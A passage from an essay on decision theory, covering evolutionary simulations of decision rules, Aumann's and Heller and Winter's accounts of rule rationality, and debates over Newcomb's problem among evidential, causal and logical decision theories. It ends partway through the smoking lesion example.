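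In decisions against chance, expected-utility players took over most runs when there were five or seven actions, while regret minimizers did best when there were three. Results were closer in random games, where the rules did about equally well with three actions. With seven, expected-utility players did best, although maximin and regret players survived to the end in about a fifth of the runs. But when every game was a coordination game, in which the best reply to any action is the same action, either maximin or regret players took over every run.

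The coordination game at the start of this section shows how this can happen. Suppose everyone puts the chance of the opponent playing A at between 10% and 50%. A is better if the chance is above 20%. Playing A can fall short of playing B by at most 1 in expectation (at 10%), while playing B can fall short of playing A by as much as 3 (at 50%), so regret minimizers always play A and earn 10 each when they meet. An expected-utility player who picks a probability at random from the range will play B a quarter of the time. If two such players pick separately, they average about 6.4. If they share one random pick, they always coordinate, though sometimes on B, and average 8.25.

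Galeazzi and Rich tested both possibilities. They gave all expected-utility players the same randomly picked belief in each game, but these players still rarely survived. In another version, they shifted each player's set of beliefs by about five percentage points in a random direction, so that the maximin and regret players no longer had identical beliefs either. The results hardly changed. Galeazzi and Rich conclude that the decision rules themselves made a difference, because expected-utility players often coordinated on worse outcomes.

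This is correct but incomplete, because the expected-utility players were acting on an arbitrary belief. In the example, a player who took the middle of the range, 30%, would always play A and do as well as a regret minimizer. A maximin player uses the whole range but would choose B, because B's worst expected payoff is 2.5 and A's is 1.9. So using the whole range is neither necessary nor sufficient for doing well in this game. The simulations are stronger evidence against picking a belief at random than against expected utility.

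Galeazzi and Rich also faced a version of the clone problem. They left a second regret rule out of the games because it usually chose the same action as maximin. In coordination games, the two types would have supported each other as if they were one type with twice the numbers.

### Learning from earlier games

Most of these simulations gave players no chance to learn from experience. Robalino and Robson (2014), in *The Evolution of Strategic Sophistication*, asked when it helps to learn what other people want. In their model, players take turns moving through a fixed sequence of choices, but the final outcomes vary from game to game, and new ones keep appearing. Players know their own preferences and can see others' past choices. Naive players learn how to act in each situation separately, while sophisticated players infer others' preferences from those choices and use what they inferred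 in new games.

The sophisticated player has the advantage because it has less to learn. If two players each have one move with two options, the game has four possible endings. With 20 outcomes available, there are 160,000 ways to assign outcomes to those endings, but only 190 pairs of outcomes that a player might have to choose between. With 40 outcomes, the numbers are 2.56 million and 780. A naive player keeps meeting unfamiliar games long after a sophisticated one has seen how the opponent ranks most of the pairs.

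Robalino and Robson prove that if new outcomes arrive at an intermediate rate, one sophisticated type eventually takes over. This type works backwards from the end of the game and predicts each later move from what it has learned about other players' preferences. The result holds even if sophistication carries a small disadvantage. Earlier models, by contrast, tended to favour less sophisticated players who happened to start with a good strategy. The result is compatible with Level-1's success because Spiliopoulos and Hertwig's players met each game without any history to learn from. However, the model makes learning easy by assuming that players always take a dominant action when they have one, so their final moves reveal their preferences.

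Learning is harder when a player's own choices determine what they can observe. Klein, Marx and Scheller (2020), in *Rationality in context*, studied pairs who bargain over how to divide 4 points a round. Each player demands either 3 or 1. If both demand 3, they get nothing and try again. Once either demands 1, they keep the resulting division for the rest of the match. If both demand 1 at once, they get 2 each. Suppose a match lasts ten rounds, and one player would hold out for 3 for two rounds and the other for five. They earn nothing for two rounds, and then the first player gets 1 and the second gets 3 in each of the remaining eight, for totals of 8 and 24.

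The player who holds out longer learns exactly when the other gave in, while the player who gives in first learns only that the other would have lasted longer. A player who believes that most people are stubborn will therefore give in early and see little evidence that could correct the belief. Klein and colleagues found that expected-utility maximizers did worse than players with other strategies, and they attribute this to how actions affect the quality of later beliefs. They take the result as a challenge to expected utility as a standard of rationality. I think it more accurately challenges maximizing the payoff of each match separately, since a player who planned over the whole series would count useful information as a benefit of holding out.

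### How much depends on the choice of games

These rankings may follow from the games and beliefs that the researchers chose. The flat-belief rule's success in random games largely does, because independent payoffs make the flat belief correct against opponents who consider only their own payoffs.

Minimax regret's lead over maximin is less fragile. If the game at the start of this section makes up a share m of play and its twin makes up the rest, minimax regret earns more than maximin against both kinds of opponent as long as m is between 20% and 80%. Above 80%, each rule earns more than the other against opponents who use it, so the outcome depends on which is more common at the start. Below 20%, each earns more against opponents who use the other rule, and the two can coexist. Minimax regret's lead can therefore disappear if nearly all games reward coordination. Galeazzi and Rich's results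 fit this, since maximin did at least as well as regret minimization in their coordination games and was the strongest rule with three actions.

Spiliopoulos and Hertwig also varied their assumptions. Level-1 and Dominance-1 did even better when players could see all their own payoffs and only the opponent's were hidden, and a simpler method of guessing hidden payoffs made almost no difference. The shape of the payoff distribution could matter, though, and needs its own test. They argue that drawing payoffs from a uniform distribution instead of a bell curve would leave the ranking unchanged, reasoning that every rule makes the same choices after any transformation that preserves the order of payoffs. This is not true of Level-1, because it adds payoffs up. It prefers an action that earns 0 or 10 to one that always earns 4, but its preference reverses if each payoff is replaced by its square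 root.

The objection is weaker against Galeazzi and Franke's main claim, which is only that players who value something other than their actual payoffs can sometimes win an evolutionary contest. One plausible environment is enough to establish that. To say which rule people should use, we need to know how often they face each kind of game, and independent random payoffs are a poor guide to this. Ignoring ties, one action dominates in half of all random symmetric games with two actions, and players using any of the three basic rules choose it. Only one in twelve of all random symmetric two-action games is a prisoner's dilemma, and players using any of the three rules defect in it.

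## Can a rule that errs in some games be the better rule?

In the mostly trusting population of the opening example, the trusting rule earns more than the cautious one, but a player who defects in the prisoner's dilemma and hunts stag does better still. So the trusting rule's good average doesn't explain why anyone should follow it instead of making an exception for the prisoner's dilemma. Economists have offered two explanations: spotting exceptions takes thought and information, and other people may treat a player who makes them differently.

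### Aumann's distinction

In *Rule Rationality vs. Act Rationality*, the game theorist Robert Aumann (2008) contrasts two ways of pursuing one's own interests. An act-rational person chooses the best act in each situation. A rule-rational person follows a rule that does best overall in situations of the same kind, even if it sometimes leads to a worse act. Aumann adapts the contrast from moral philosophy, where act utilitarians judge each act by its benefit to society and rule utilitarians judge rules that way.

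The main example is the ultimatum game, in which one of two strangers proposes how to divide 100 Deutschmarks and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. A responder who cares only about the money in this one game should accept any positive offer. In experiments by Werner Güth and colleagues, however, most proposers offered 35 marks or more, and some responders turned down 20. Aumann argues that people follow the rule "don't let people kick you in the stomach" out of pride and a desire for revenge. Outside the laboratory, someone who accepts a poor offer gets a reputation for doing so. Nobody will find out in the experiment, but responders still feel the same pride.

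Animals can be rule-rational too. The entomologist Andreas Bertsch let young bees learn that blue artificial flowers held nectar and yellow ones did not. He then moved the nectar to the yellow flowers, and the bees kept visiting the blue ones until they starved. Only young bees can learn which flowers hold nectar. This limit works well in a meadow, where the flowers that give nectar one week usually give it the next.

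Some people adopt such rules deliberately. The economist Reinhard Selten was tired of guessing the German weather, so he always carried an umbrella, even in the Negev desert in summer. Aumann fastens his seat belt even to drive around the block, because deciding whether he needs it would take longer than the drive.

Aumann offers all this as a description of how people behave. He thinks rule rationality is usually foolish advice unless checking each case is too much bother, and he would tell the student to take the 20 marks. *Naturalized Rationality, Evolutionary Psychology and Economic Theory* (2013) argues that the idea is only a call for evolutionary explanations of behaviour, not a new paradigm for economics. It is also unclear which situations count as the same kind. The student's choice falls under the rule about kicks in the stomach, but it also falls under "take free money", which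 gives the opposite answer. Someone who groups situations after seeing how people behaved can make almost any behaviour look rule-rational.

### The case for making an exception

Some invented numbers show what a responder gains and loses by turning down low offers. Suppose that proposers who know the responder's habits offer 35 marks to someone who rejects low offers and 20 to someone who accepts them. Proposers who know nothing about the responder offer 20. If 80% of proposers know the responder's habits, the averages are:

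| Rule | Proposer knows responder | Proposer doesn't | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Reject low offers | 35 | 0 | 28 |
| Reject low offers unless anonymous | 35 | 20 | 32 |

Rejecting all low offers beats accepting everything when more than four sevenths of proposers know the responder. But whatever the mix, the third rule does at least as well as the other two in both columns. This illustrates the main objection to rule rationality, which is that a player who recognises the exception should depart from the rule.

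Evolution can also favour the exception. *On an Evolutionary Foundation of Neuroeconomics* (Schipper, 2008) restates a result by Fabrizio Germano about rules that evolve while chance selects a new game each period. If players can tell enough games apart, evolution can produce rules that avoid strictly dominated actions, both in each game and in the average of all the games. The trusting rule would not survive under those conditions, because the rule that defects in the prisoner's dilemma and hunts stag earns half a point more on average against every opponent in the example.

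The result assumes that players don't influence which games come up, and Schipper gives an example where it fails because they do. For instance, someone who defects today may be invited to fewer stag hunts tomorrow.

The objection also assumes that recognising the exception costs nothing. In the table, the third rule leads the second by 4 marks, so it falls behind if telling the cases apart costs more than that per offer. The exception saves 20 marks when it applies, but it applies to only one offer in five, and the responder has to check every offer.

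### Rules that save thought

*Can Game(s) Theory Explain Culture?* (Bednar and Page, 2005) models this kind of burden. Its players face several games at once and use a simple machine to play each one. Each of the machine's internal states specifies an action, and the opponent's move determines which state comes next. Constant defection needs one state and tit for tat needs two. Extra states use up mental capacity, but players can reuse parts of one machine in another game.

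How someone plays the prisoner's dilemma therefore depends on what else they play. Suppose that two tit for tat players earn 2 points a round each, two constant defectors earn 1 each, and learning tit for tat takes effort worth 1.5 points a round. People who already use tit for tat in another game don't have to learn it for the prisoner's dilemma, so they cooperate. People whose other game rewards constant selfishness would gain only 1 point a round from learning it, which is less than the effort is worth, so they defect in both games. An observer who saw only the prisoner's dilemma might conclude that the two groups had different values.

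Bednar and Page use this to explain culture. They argue that communities facing different sets of games develop different habits and carry them from one game to another. They cite experiments in fifteen small-scale societies, where people whose daily work required cooperation, such as hunting whales, tended to cooperate more in the experimental games. This fits the model, but a general norm of sharing could produce the same pattern even if people weren't reusing habits to save thought.

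Other models explain how players come to treat games as similar. *Rule Rationality* (Heller and Winter, 2015) describes two. In Larry Samuelson's 2001 model, players lump different bargaining games together so that they can concentrate on competitive tournaments. In Friederike Mengel's 2012 model, players simultaneously learn which games to group and how to play each group.

A player who groups games in effect plays their average. Since the two games in the opening example average out to a stag hunt, such a player can reasonably cooperate in both if enough others do. Veronika Grimm and Mengel found signs of grouping in an experiment with 100 rounds, each using a game drawn at random from a small set. Unless the set was very simple, what people learned in one game affected how they played the others. A model in which some players respond to the average game in each category could reproduce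 the results.

In *Behavioral spillovers and cognitive load in multiple games* (2012), Bednar, Chen and colleagues had each subject play two different games at the same time, with a different opponent in each. The strategies people chose in one game, and how efficient the outcomes were, depended on which other game they were playing. The researchers used entropy to measure how much each game's outcomes varied. For a game with four possible outcomes, entropy is 2 bits if all four are equally common, but only about 0.24 bits if one occurs 97% of the time and the others 1% each. Common strategies in low-entropy games tended to carry over to high-entropy games, so habits seem to spread from games where most people play alike to games where play varies more.

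When people play both games from the start, it is hard to tell which game is affecting the other. In *Directional behavioral spillover and cognitive load effects in multiple repeated games* (2018), subjects played the same game with two partners for 100 rounds, then switched to a new game with one partner while continuing the old game with the other. This let the researchers look separately for effects of the old game on the new one and of the new game on the old one.

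These spillovers fit the mental-effort explanation better than the one based on other people's reactions. Subjects in the 2012 experiment played their two games against different opponents, so cooperating with one could not directly earn cooperation from the other. But the spillovers don't show that the habits left the subjects better off, because a strategy that saves effort in one game may lose more than that effort is worth in another.

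### Rules that change what opponents do

Heller and Winter study the second explanation with a model in which the players choose the groupings themselves:

1. Each player sorts the possible games into groups.
2. Each player learns how the other has sorted them.
3. Chance draws a game, and each player chooses an action. A player must act the same way in every game of a group, though the action can be a random mixture.

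A player who groups two games together may know that they differ but commits to ignoring the difference, as a shop does when it refuses all late returns. In equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing actions, or by changing groups once the other player has responded. Heller and Winter think of the groups as selected by evolution or cultural learning, so nobody has to work out which are best.

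Their first example combines a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt that are equally common. The table gives a player's payoffs when the opponent cooperates and when the opponent defects:

| Action | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 9 or 0 | 9 or 0 | 9 or 0 |
| Defect | 9.5 or 1 | 8.5 or 1 | 9 or 1 |

Two players who treat the games separately defect in the prisoner's dilemma and earn 1 each. Even if they cooperate in the stag hunt, they average only 5 across the games. If both group the games and cooperate throughout, they average 9.

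A player could try to gain half a point by separating the games and defecting only in the prisoner's dilemma. But the opponent would learn of this before playing. An opponent who still groups the games could earn at most 4.5 on average by cooperating, and 4.75 by defecting. The opponent therefore defects in both games, and the player who separated them gets 1 point instead of 9.

Cooperation in this equilibrium is not evolutionarily stable. Among players who group the games, a constant defector earns 9 against a cooperator, the same as another cooperator would, and does better than a cooperator against other defectors, so a few defectors could spread. Making the stag hunt slightly more common fixes this. But if the stag hunt makes up more than two thirds of play, the opponent may do better to keep cooperating with someone who makes the exception, so the exception can raise that player's payoff.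 With these payoffs, the rule is most secure when the stag hunt accounts for between half and two thirds of play.

In another of their examples, only one player needs a coarse rule. Player 1 can cooperate or choose one of two selfish actions, and player 2 chooses left or right. Player 2 prefers left if player 1 cooperates and right otherwise. There are two equally likely games, which differ only in which selfish action works. Player 1's payoffs are:

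| Action | Against left | Against right |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 9 | 0 |
| The selfish action that works | 10 | 1 |
| The selfish action that doesn't | 7 | −2 |
| Either selfish action, without telling the games apart | 8.5 | −0.5 |

If player 1 tells the games apart, the selfish action that works in the current game is always best, so player 2 chooses right and both earn 1. If player 1 groups the games, cooperating is always best, so player 2 chooses left and both earn 9. Player 1 therefore gains 8 points by giving up the ability to tell the games apart, as long as player 2 knows that player 1 has done so.

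Heller and Winter apply the same idea to used cars. Suppose a car's value to the seller is equally likely to be any amount from 0 to 1, and the buyer values it 1.5 times as much. A seller who considers each car's exact value will accept a price of p only for cars worth less than p. Those cars are worth p/2 on average to the seller and 0.75p to the buyer, so the buyer refuses at any price. But a seller who treats all cars worth between 0.5 and 1 alike will sell any car for 0.75, which is what the average car is worth to the buyer. This seller sometimes sells a car worth 0.9 for 0.75, but gains 0.25 per sale on average, while the seller who considers exact values never sells anything.

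### When moving first is worth nothing

These rules work by committing a player in advance, so they matter most in games where commitment is valuable. Heller and Winter call a Nash equilibrium Stackelberg-stable if neither player could guarantee a higher payoff by moving first and letting the other see the move. A game is Stackelberg-stable if it has at least one such equilibrium. The Cournot duopoly discussed earlier is not Stackelberg-stable, because a firm that commits to producing 6 units earns more than it does in equilibrium.

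Heller and Winter prove that if every game is Stackelberg-stable, there is an act-rational equilibrium, in which both players treat each game separately and play a Nash equilibrium in it. They also prove that for any unstable game, some mixture of it with stable games has no act-rational equilibrium. To prove this, they combine the unstable game with a much more common zero-sum game whose only safe strategy is the one a player would like to commit to in the unstable game. By grouping the two games, the player makes the commitment believable.

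The first theorem shows only that act rationality can survive, and players may still earn more by following a coarse rule. The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are both stable, but the act-rational equilibria in the first example give at most 5 points, while the coarse rule gives 9. Players have less to gain from a coarse rule when their interests are completely opposed or completely aligned. If every game is constant-sum, all equilibria have the same average payoff. If every game has an outcome that both players like best, they can do better by treating each game separately than by following any rule that errs.

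Heller and Winter expect Nash equilibrium to predict behaviour better in stable games, and they cite supporting experiments on zero-sum and coordination games. The prisoner's dilemma fits this expectation less well, because it is stable but people cooperate about 37% of the time in one-shot experiments, according to a meta-analysis by Mengel cited in *The Benefits of Coarse Preferences* (Halpern, Heller and Winter, 2024). People may cooperate because they group the game with others, as in the first example, or because they care about the other player.

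Halpern and colleagues offer another explanation, which needs only one game. Their players group payoffs instead of games. Suppose that mutual cooperation earns each player 10, a lone defector earns 11 and a lone cooperator earns nothing. Players who regard every payoff of 10 or more as equally good have no reason to defect against a cooperator. But they still mind earning nothing, so they defect once the other player does. An opponent who drops this attitude and defects for the extra point therefore can't keep earning it.

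Halpern and colleagues find that, in a broad class of games, when both players group payoffs in this way, each treats the other better than a strict payoff maximizer would. If only one firm in a Cournot market does so, it treats its rival worse, producing more than its most profitable reply, and the rival cuts back. These conclusions depend on how opponents respond when a player changes groupings. If any equilibrium response is allowed, the theory can support almost every outcome that gives each player at least what they could guarantee alone. Halpern and colleagues therefore prefer to count only responses that players could reach through a series of changes, each of which looks like an improvement to the player making it.

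### Where the two replies fail

The effort of checking for exceptions does not justify a rule's errors when the exceptions are easy to recognise or the stakes are high. The student in the ultimatum game already knows that the encounter is anonymous, so has nothing left to check. Skuse (2022), in *Economics Embracing our Warts and All Selves*, reports an example with higher stakes, from Daniel McFadden's research on American drug insurance for older people. About 90% of members keep the same plan each year, even when their medical needs and the plan's costs change substantially. McFadden estimates that inattention raises spending on prescription drugs by about 20%. Comparing some 50 plans is tedious, but for many people the savings would probably be worth the effort.

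The reply from observability fails when others are unlikely to notice the exception, but how likely they need to be varies greatly. In the example with the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, a secret exception gains 0.25 points on average. If the opponent notices, the player loses 8.5, having gone to hunt stag alone. The exception therefore doesn't pay if the chance of detection is at least 1 in 35. In the example with two selfish actions, player 1 loses 1 point if the coarse rule goes unnoticed and gains 8 if player 2 sees it, so the chance must be at least 1 in 9. (Heller and Winter give 1 in 8.)

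In their version of the ultimatum game, ignoring the differences between games serves the responder as well as making exceptions only if the proposer is certain to notice the exceptions. Two players divide a dollar, and in half the games, the long ones, the responder can reject the first offer and make a final one. If both players ignore the difference between long and short games, the proposer always offers 50 cents and the responder accepts. A responder who secretly tells the games apart can take the 50 cents in the short game and hold out for the whole dollar in the long one, for an average of 75 cents. If the proposer notices, the responder still averages 50 cents, so the responder loses nothing by making the exception and gains if the proposer doesn't notice.

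The rule's benefit comes from what the opponent expects, so even if the opponent can observe the rule perfectly, the player still gains by breaking it once the opponent has acted on that expectation. (Newcomb's problem has the same structure, and David Gauthier's "constrained maximizers" face a similar temptation.) Heller and Winter avoid this problem by assuming that players cannot break their rules. Religion, professional pride or company policy can sometimes bind people in this way, and others may be able to tell. Heller and Winter cite evidence that watching 30 seconds of conversation before a game helps people predict the players' choices.

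The answer for Aumann's student therefore depends on whether the student can set pride aside. If not, losing 20 marks in the laboratory may be worth it for the better offers that pride brings elsewhere. If the student can do so for one anonymous game without becoming easier to push around in others, neither reply gives a reason to refuse the money.

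## Should we judge the act or the rule behind it?

A player whose rule earns good treatment from others can often gain by breaking the rule once they have treated the player well. Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, reduces this temptation to a single choice. A player can take an opaque box alone (one-boxing) or take both it and a transparent box holding $1,000 (two-boxing). The player knows that a predictor who is right 99% of the time predicted this choice the day before, and put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if the prediction was one-boxing but left it empty otherwise.

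| | Million in the opaque box | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

One-boxers find the million 99% of the time and average $990,000. Two-boxers find it 1% of the time and average 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. But whether the million is there is already settled when the player chooses, and either way, taking both boxes adds $1,000.

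Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, repeats James Joyce's version of Newcomb's problem, which makes the case for taking the extra money more persuasive. On Monday, a psychologist offers you $1,000 in the street. The Friday before, he put a million dollars in your bank account if he expected you to refuse, so refusing now cannot add anything to the account.

### Three theories of choice

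Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule of choosing the act that would be the best news to learn one had chosen. Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule of choosing the act whose causal effects one expects to be best. Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, writes their scores for an act A as

EDT: V(A) = Σ P(K | A) · u(A,K)

CDT: U(A) = Σ P(K) · u(A,K)

Here K stands for the possible circumstances that the act can't affect, and u(A,K) is the value of doing A in circumstance K. The theories differ only in the probabilities they use. In Newcomb's problem, EDT uses a 99% chance of the million for one-boxing and 1% for two-boxing, which gives averages of $990,000 and $11,000. One-boxing has the higher average if the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. CDT uses the same probability p of the million for both acts, because neither act can change what is in the box.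 The averages are then $1,000,000p for one-boxing and $1,000,000p + $1,000 for two-boxing, so two-boxing is better by $1,000 whatever p is.

Logical decision theories (LDT) include timeless, updateless and functional decision theory. Followers of these theories choose as if their decision sets the output of every copy or prediction of their decision procedure. The predictor's forecast is one such prediction, so LDT followers treat the forecast and their choice as settled together, and take one box.

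EDT and LDT followers choose differently if both boxes are transparent. Suppose the predictor leaves the million only for someone it predicts will take one box whatever they see. An EDT follower can already see the contents, so the choice provides no further evidence about them, and the EDT follower takes both boxes, as a CDT follower does. An LDT follower takes one. The averages are again $11,000 for those who take both boxes and $990,000 for those who take one, but EDT followers are now in the poorer group. However, the LDT follower's policy is awkward in the 1% of cases where the predictor gets it wrong, because the follower takes a box they can see is empty and leaves the $1,000 in the other.

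### "Why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers like to ask two-boxers why, if they are so smart, they aren't rich. Ahmed and Price (2012), in *Arntzenius on 'Why ain'cha rich?'*, defend this argument, and Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, sets out their version roughly as follows:

1. One-boxers earn more on average than two-boxers.
2. Everyone can see that this is so.
3. One-boxing therefore foreseeably does better.
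4. CDT therefore commits its followers to the foreseeably worse option.
5. If everyone knows that one way of choosing does better on average, it is the rational way to choose.

Hardly anyone disputes the first two steps. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), David Lewis accepted that one-boxers get millions and two-boxers get thousands, but denied that this counts against two-boxing. He argued that two-boxers never had a choice about the million, because the box that could have held it was already empty when they chose. In his words, "the riches were reserved for the irrational". He said the predictor "pre-rewards" irrationality, since the choice doesn't cause the reward.

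Lewis hoped that one-boxers would have to accept this too, whatever they thought rationality was, but he decided that they don't. If a predictor announced a million for whichever choice EDT condemns, a player who believed the announcement would find that choice excellent news, so EDT would recommend the very choice it was supposed to condemn. An EDT follower can therefore never be sure, when choosing, that the irrational choice comes with a fortune, whereas a CDT follower in Newcomb's problem believes exactly that. Both sides can hold their positions consistently, and Lewis called it a standoff.

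Greene objects to reading this reply as a claim that somebody is penalising people for being rational. The predictor rewards people it expects to one-box, and would do so whether or not one-boxing was irrational. Greene concludes that defenders of CDT should simply accept that rational people do worse in this problem.

### Did the two groups have the same opportunities?

Wells develops the reply for CDT by changing what the predictor looks at. Suppose an observer puts the million in the opaque box for people with blue eyes. If blue-eyed people happened to take one box and everyone else took both, the one-boxers would be much richer, but their eye colour would explain this, and each one-boxer would have given up $1,000. Then suppose Newcomb's predictor uses a brain scan and fills the box for people with a neural property that one-boxers tend to have. Wells argues that this property explains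 the one-boxers' wealth just as eye colour did.

The comparison isn't perfect. Eye colour has nothing to do with how people decide, whereas the scan is useful only because the neural property goes with a tendency to take one box. This difference matters a great deal if we are judging the tendency, but not if we are judging what someone does after the scan, as Wells is.

Philosophers who think the argument ends in deadlock start from a principle both sides can accept. A comparison is fair only if the two groups are in the same circumstances, apart from their decisions and whatever those decisions make a difference to. If "make a difference to" means "cause", the comparison is unfair, because one group faces a full box and the other an empty one. If it means "give evidence of", the decisions do make a difference to the boxes' contents, so the comparison is fair. The argument therefore works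 against CDT only for someone who has already rejected the causal reading.

Schwarz, in *Why ain'cha rich?* (a 2021 blog post), gets to a similar place by asking when two people face the same choice. There are at least three answers, and each favours a different pattern of choices:

| People face the same choice if they share | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes |
|---|---|---|
| The same information when they choose | One box earns more | Both boxes earn more |
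| The same facts outside their control, including what is in the boxes | Both boxes earn more | Both boxes earn more |
| The same general description of the problem | One box earns more | One box earns more |

The philosopher Arif Ahmed uses the first standard and Schwarz the second, while functional decision theory seems to require something like the third. Schwarz admits to having no argument for the second that an opponent would have to accept, but thinks the others are no better supported. This seems right as far as the averages go, since they measure how a group did but don't determine which people belong in it.

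In *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, Ahmed draws on work outside decision theory to argue against the appeal to opportunities. In Harry Frankfurt's well-known cases, someone stands ready to force a person to act in a certain way, but never has to, because the person does it unprompted. Many philosophers conclude that the person had no opportunity to do otherwise. Ahmed argues that anyone who says this can't also defend two-boxers by saying that they had no opportunity to get the million. The conflict is clearest when the would-be intervener relies on a forecast. If we hold the forecast fixed, as two-boxers want to do with the boxes, the person could have acted differently without anyone stepping in. Two-boxers can avoid the conflict by rejecting the usual reading of Frankfurt's cases, so the argument is a problem for people who hold both views, not for CDT by itself.

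### When followers of EDT end up poorer

If being rich is a sign of rationality, EDT should win every such comparison with CDT. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) describes a case, devised by Frank Arntzenius, where EDT seems to lose. The Yankees beat the Red Sox in 90% of their games. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the player whether the bet will win.

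| | Player hears "you will win" | Player hears "you will lose" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yankees bettors | +$1 (90% of games) | −$2 (10%) | +$0.70 |
| Red Sox bettors | +$2 (10%) | −$1 (90%) | −$0.70 |

Whatever the message, a bet on the Red Sox looks a dollar better, so EDT followers always make one. CDT followers ignore the message because it has no effect on the game, and they always bet on the Yankees. Over ten games, CDT followers can expect to gain $7 and EDT followers to lose $7. Red Sox bettors do better than Yankees bettors who get the same message, but they do worse overall because they get bad news nine times as often.

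Ahmed and Price reply that the example is subtly incoherent and that it averages over the wrong population. On the second point, the Red Sox bettors do earn more among people who have heard that they will win. But as Schwarz points out about a similar reply in Ahmed's later book, this amounts to judging a decision by EDT's own standard. An argument for EDT that needs this standard therefore assumes EDT.

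Wells offers a case in which nobody can complain about opportunities. A fair coin determines whether a box contains a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 bill. The player can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it, and paying is obviously foolish. But there is also a light, which a predictor controls after forecasting whether the player will pay:

- If the box holds the cheque and the forecast is "take it for free", the light is on.
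- If the box holds the bill and the forecast is "pay", the light is off.
- In the other two cases, the predictor tosses a coin to set the light.

The player can look at the light, or pay a $2,000 fee to decide without looking. With a perfect predictor, EDT gives these scores to someone who has looked:

| | Light on | Light off |
|---|---|---|
| Take the box for free | $2,667 | −$4,000 |
| Pay $3,000 for it | $3,000 | −$3,667 |

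For example, if the light is on and the player pays, the forecast must have been "pay", so the box holds the cheque. An EDT follower who looks will therefore pay whether the light is on or off, and will lose $2,000 on average. Foreseeing this, an EDT follower spends $2,000 to avoid looking, then takes the box for free, and loses $1,000 on average. A CDT follower looks, takes the box for free, and gains $1,000 on average.

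Ahmed answered in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* (2020) that the example could be any of four decision problems, and that EDT followers do at least as well as CDT followers in each. According to Weatherson, Ahmed's complaint is that the two players don't start in equivalent positions, since each knows which theory they will use later. Weatherson replies that the same complaint would defeat the original argument, because in Newcomb's problem the one-boxer also expects a full box and the two-boxer an empty one.

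Weatherson adds a case without that difference. A player sees a coin toss and says "up" or "down". A demon, who has predicted the player's strategy for both heads and tails, then guesses how the coin fell. The player's payoffs are:

| Coin and announcement | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, "up" | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, "down" | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, "up" | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, "down" | 0 | 44 |

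After heads, everyone says "up". After tails, an EDT follower says "down", expecting 44 because the demon will have foreseen this and will guess the coin correctly. They expect only 34 from saying "up", the average of 40 and 28, because a demon who expects "up" either way learns nothing and guesses at random. But someone who says "down" after tails also reveals the coin after heads, where they earn 40 instead of an average of 220, so they average 42 overall. A player who always says "up", as one version of CDT recommends, averages 127.

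EDT would have come out ahead if the payoff of 400 had been less than 60. Yet that payoff is possible only after heads, where the two theories agree. Weatherson concludes that comparing riches shows which theory it would have been best to adopt originally. A theory that evaluates each act by what can still happen, as both EDT and CDT do, shouldn't rely on that. Weatherson leaves open whether LDT, which doesn't evaluate acts this way, can use the argument.

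### Counting only the wealth a choice creates

It would be odd if rationality had nothing to do with getting what one wants. Gallow, in *Riches and Rationality*, looks for a connection that a two-boxer could accept, in the form of a conversation between a one-boxer and a two-boxer. The two-boxer's final proposal is to count only the wealth that a choice creates. With two options, A and B, the wealth that A creates is

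Σ P(K | A) · [u(A,K) − u(B,K)]

We can judge a choice A by how much more it earns, on average, than B would have earned in the circumstances that people who choose A tend to face. In Gallow's example, the predictor is right 90% of the time. One-boxers average $900,000, which is $1,000 less than they would have earned by two-boxing. Two-boxers average $101,000, which is all the money in front of them and $1,000 more than they would have earned by one-boxing. One-boxers end up richer because they tend to face better circumstances, just as an heir may be richer than a good investor.

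I find the inheritance comparison persuasive for Newcomb's problem, but the proposal has a drawback in other cases. Suppose that envelope Y contains $20. Envelope X contains $100 if a 90% accurate predictor expected the player to take Y, and is empty otherwise. Players who take X average $10, and those who take Y always get $20. But someone who takes X gives up an average of only $10 by not taking Y, while someone who takes Y gives up an average of $70 by not taking X. The proposal therefore requires taking X, and Gallow's two-boxer accepts this. Someone who takes X can't use the two-boxer's defense in Newcomb's problem, that nobody could have done better with the same boxes, because they expect that Y would have paid them more.

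### Greene's two experiments

Greene compares a decision theorist to a scientist testing a drug. An experiment changes one thing, the independent variable, and measures what follows while holding unrelated causes fixed. Decision theorists do this in thought by supposing that the player's beliefs about the problem are accurate and then working out the average results. According to Greene, the two sides of the debate over Newcomb's problem are running different experiments.

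| What the experimenter varies | What happens to the forecast | Result, with opaque or transparent boxes |
|---|---|---|
| The act | It stays fixed, because the act can't affect it | Taking both earns $1,000 more |
| The player's decision theory, starting before the forecast | It changes with the theory | A one-boxing theory earns $979,000 more |

EDT corresponds to a different kind of study, which records the results of one-boxers and two-boxers without controlling for the forecast. Like a survey, it measures a correlation rather than a causal effect.

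Greene prefers to vary the theory, as long as rewards depend on what people choose and not on the name of their theory. Bad luck, false beliefs and limited ability can all keep people from their goals, but it seems strange to add rationality to the list. Greene also draws on the economist Thomas Schelling, who judged rules in coordination games by their results. In one such game, two people in separate rooms win a prize if they name the same side of a coin. If they pick at random, they win half the time. Most people say heads and do much better, even though "say heads" is hard to derive from axioms of rational choice.

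The smoking lesion shows that judging theories by success doesn't mean copying whatever successful people do. Susan enjoys smoking. She believes that it doesn't cause cancer, but that a lesion tends to cause both smoking and cancer. Suppose that a fifth of people have the lesion, that all of them get cancer, and that nobody else does. Out of 100 people there might be:

| | With the lesion | Without it | Share who get cancer |
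|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 16 | 16 | 50% |
| Non-smokers | 4 | 64 | 6% |

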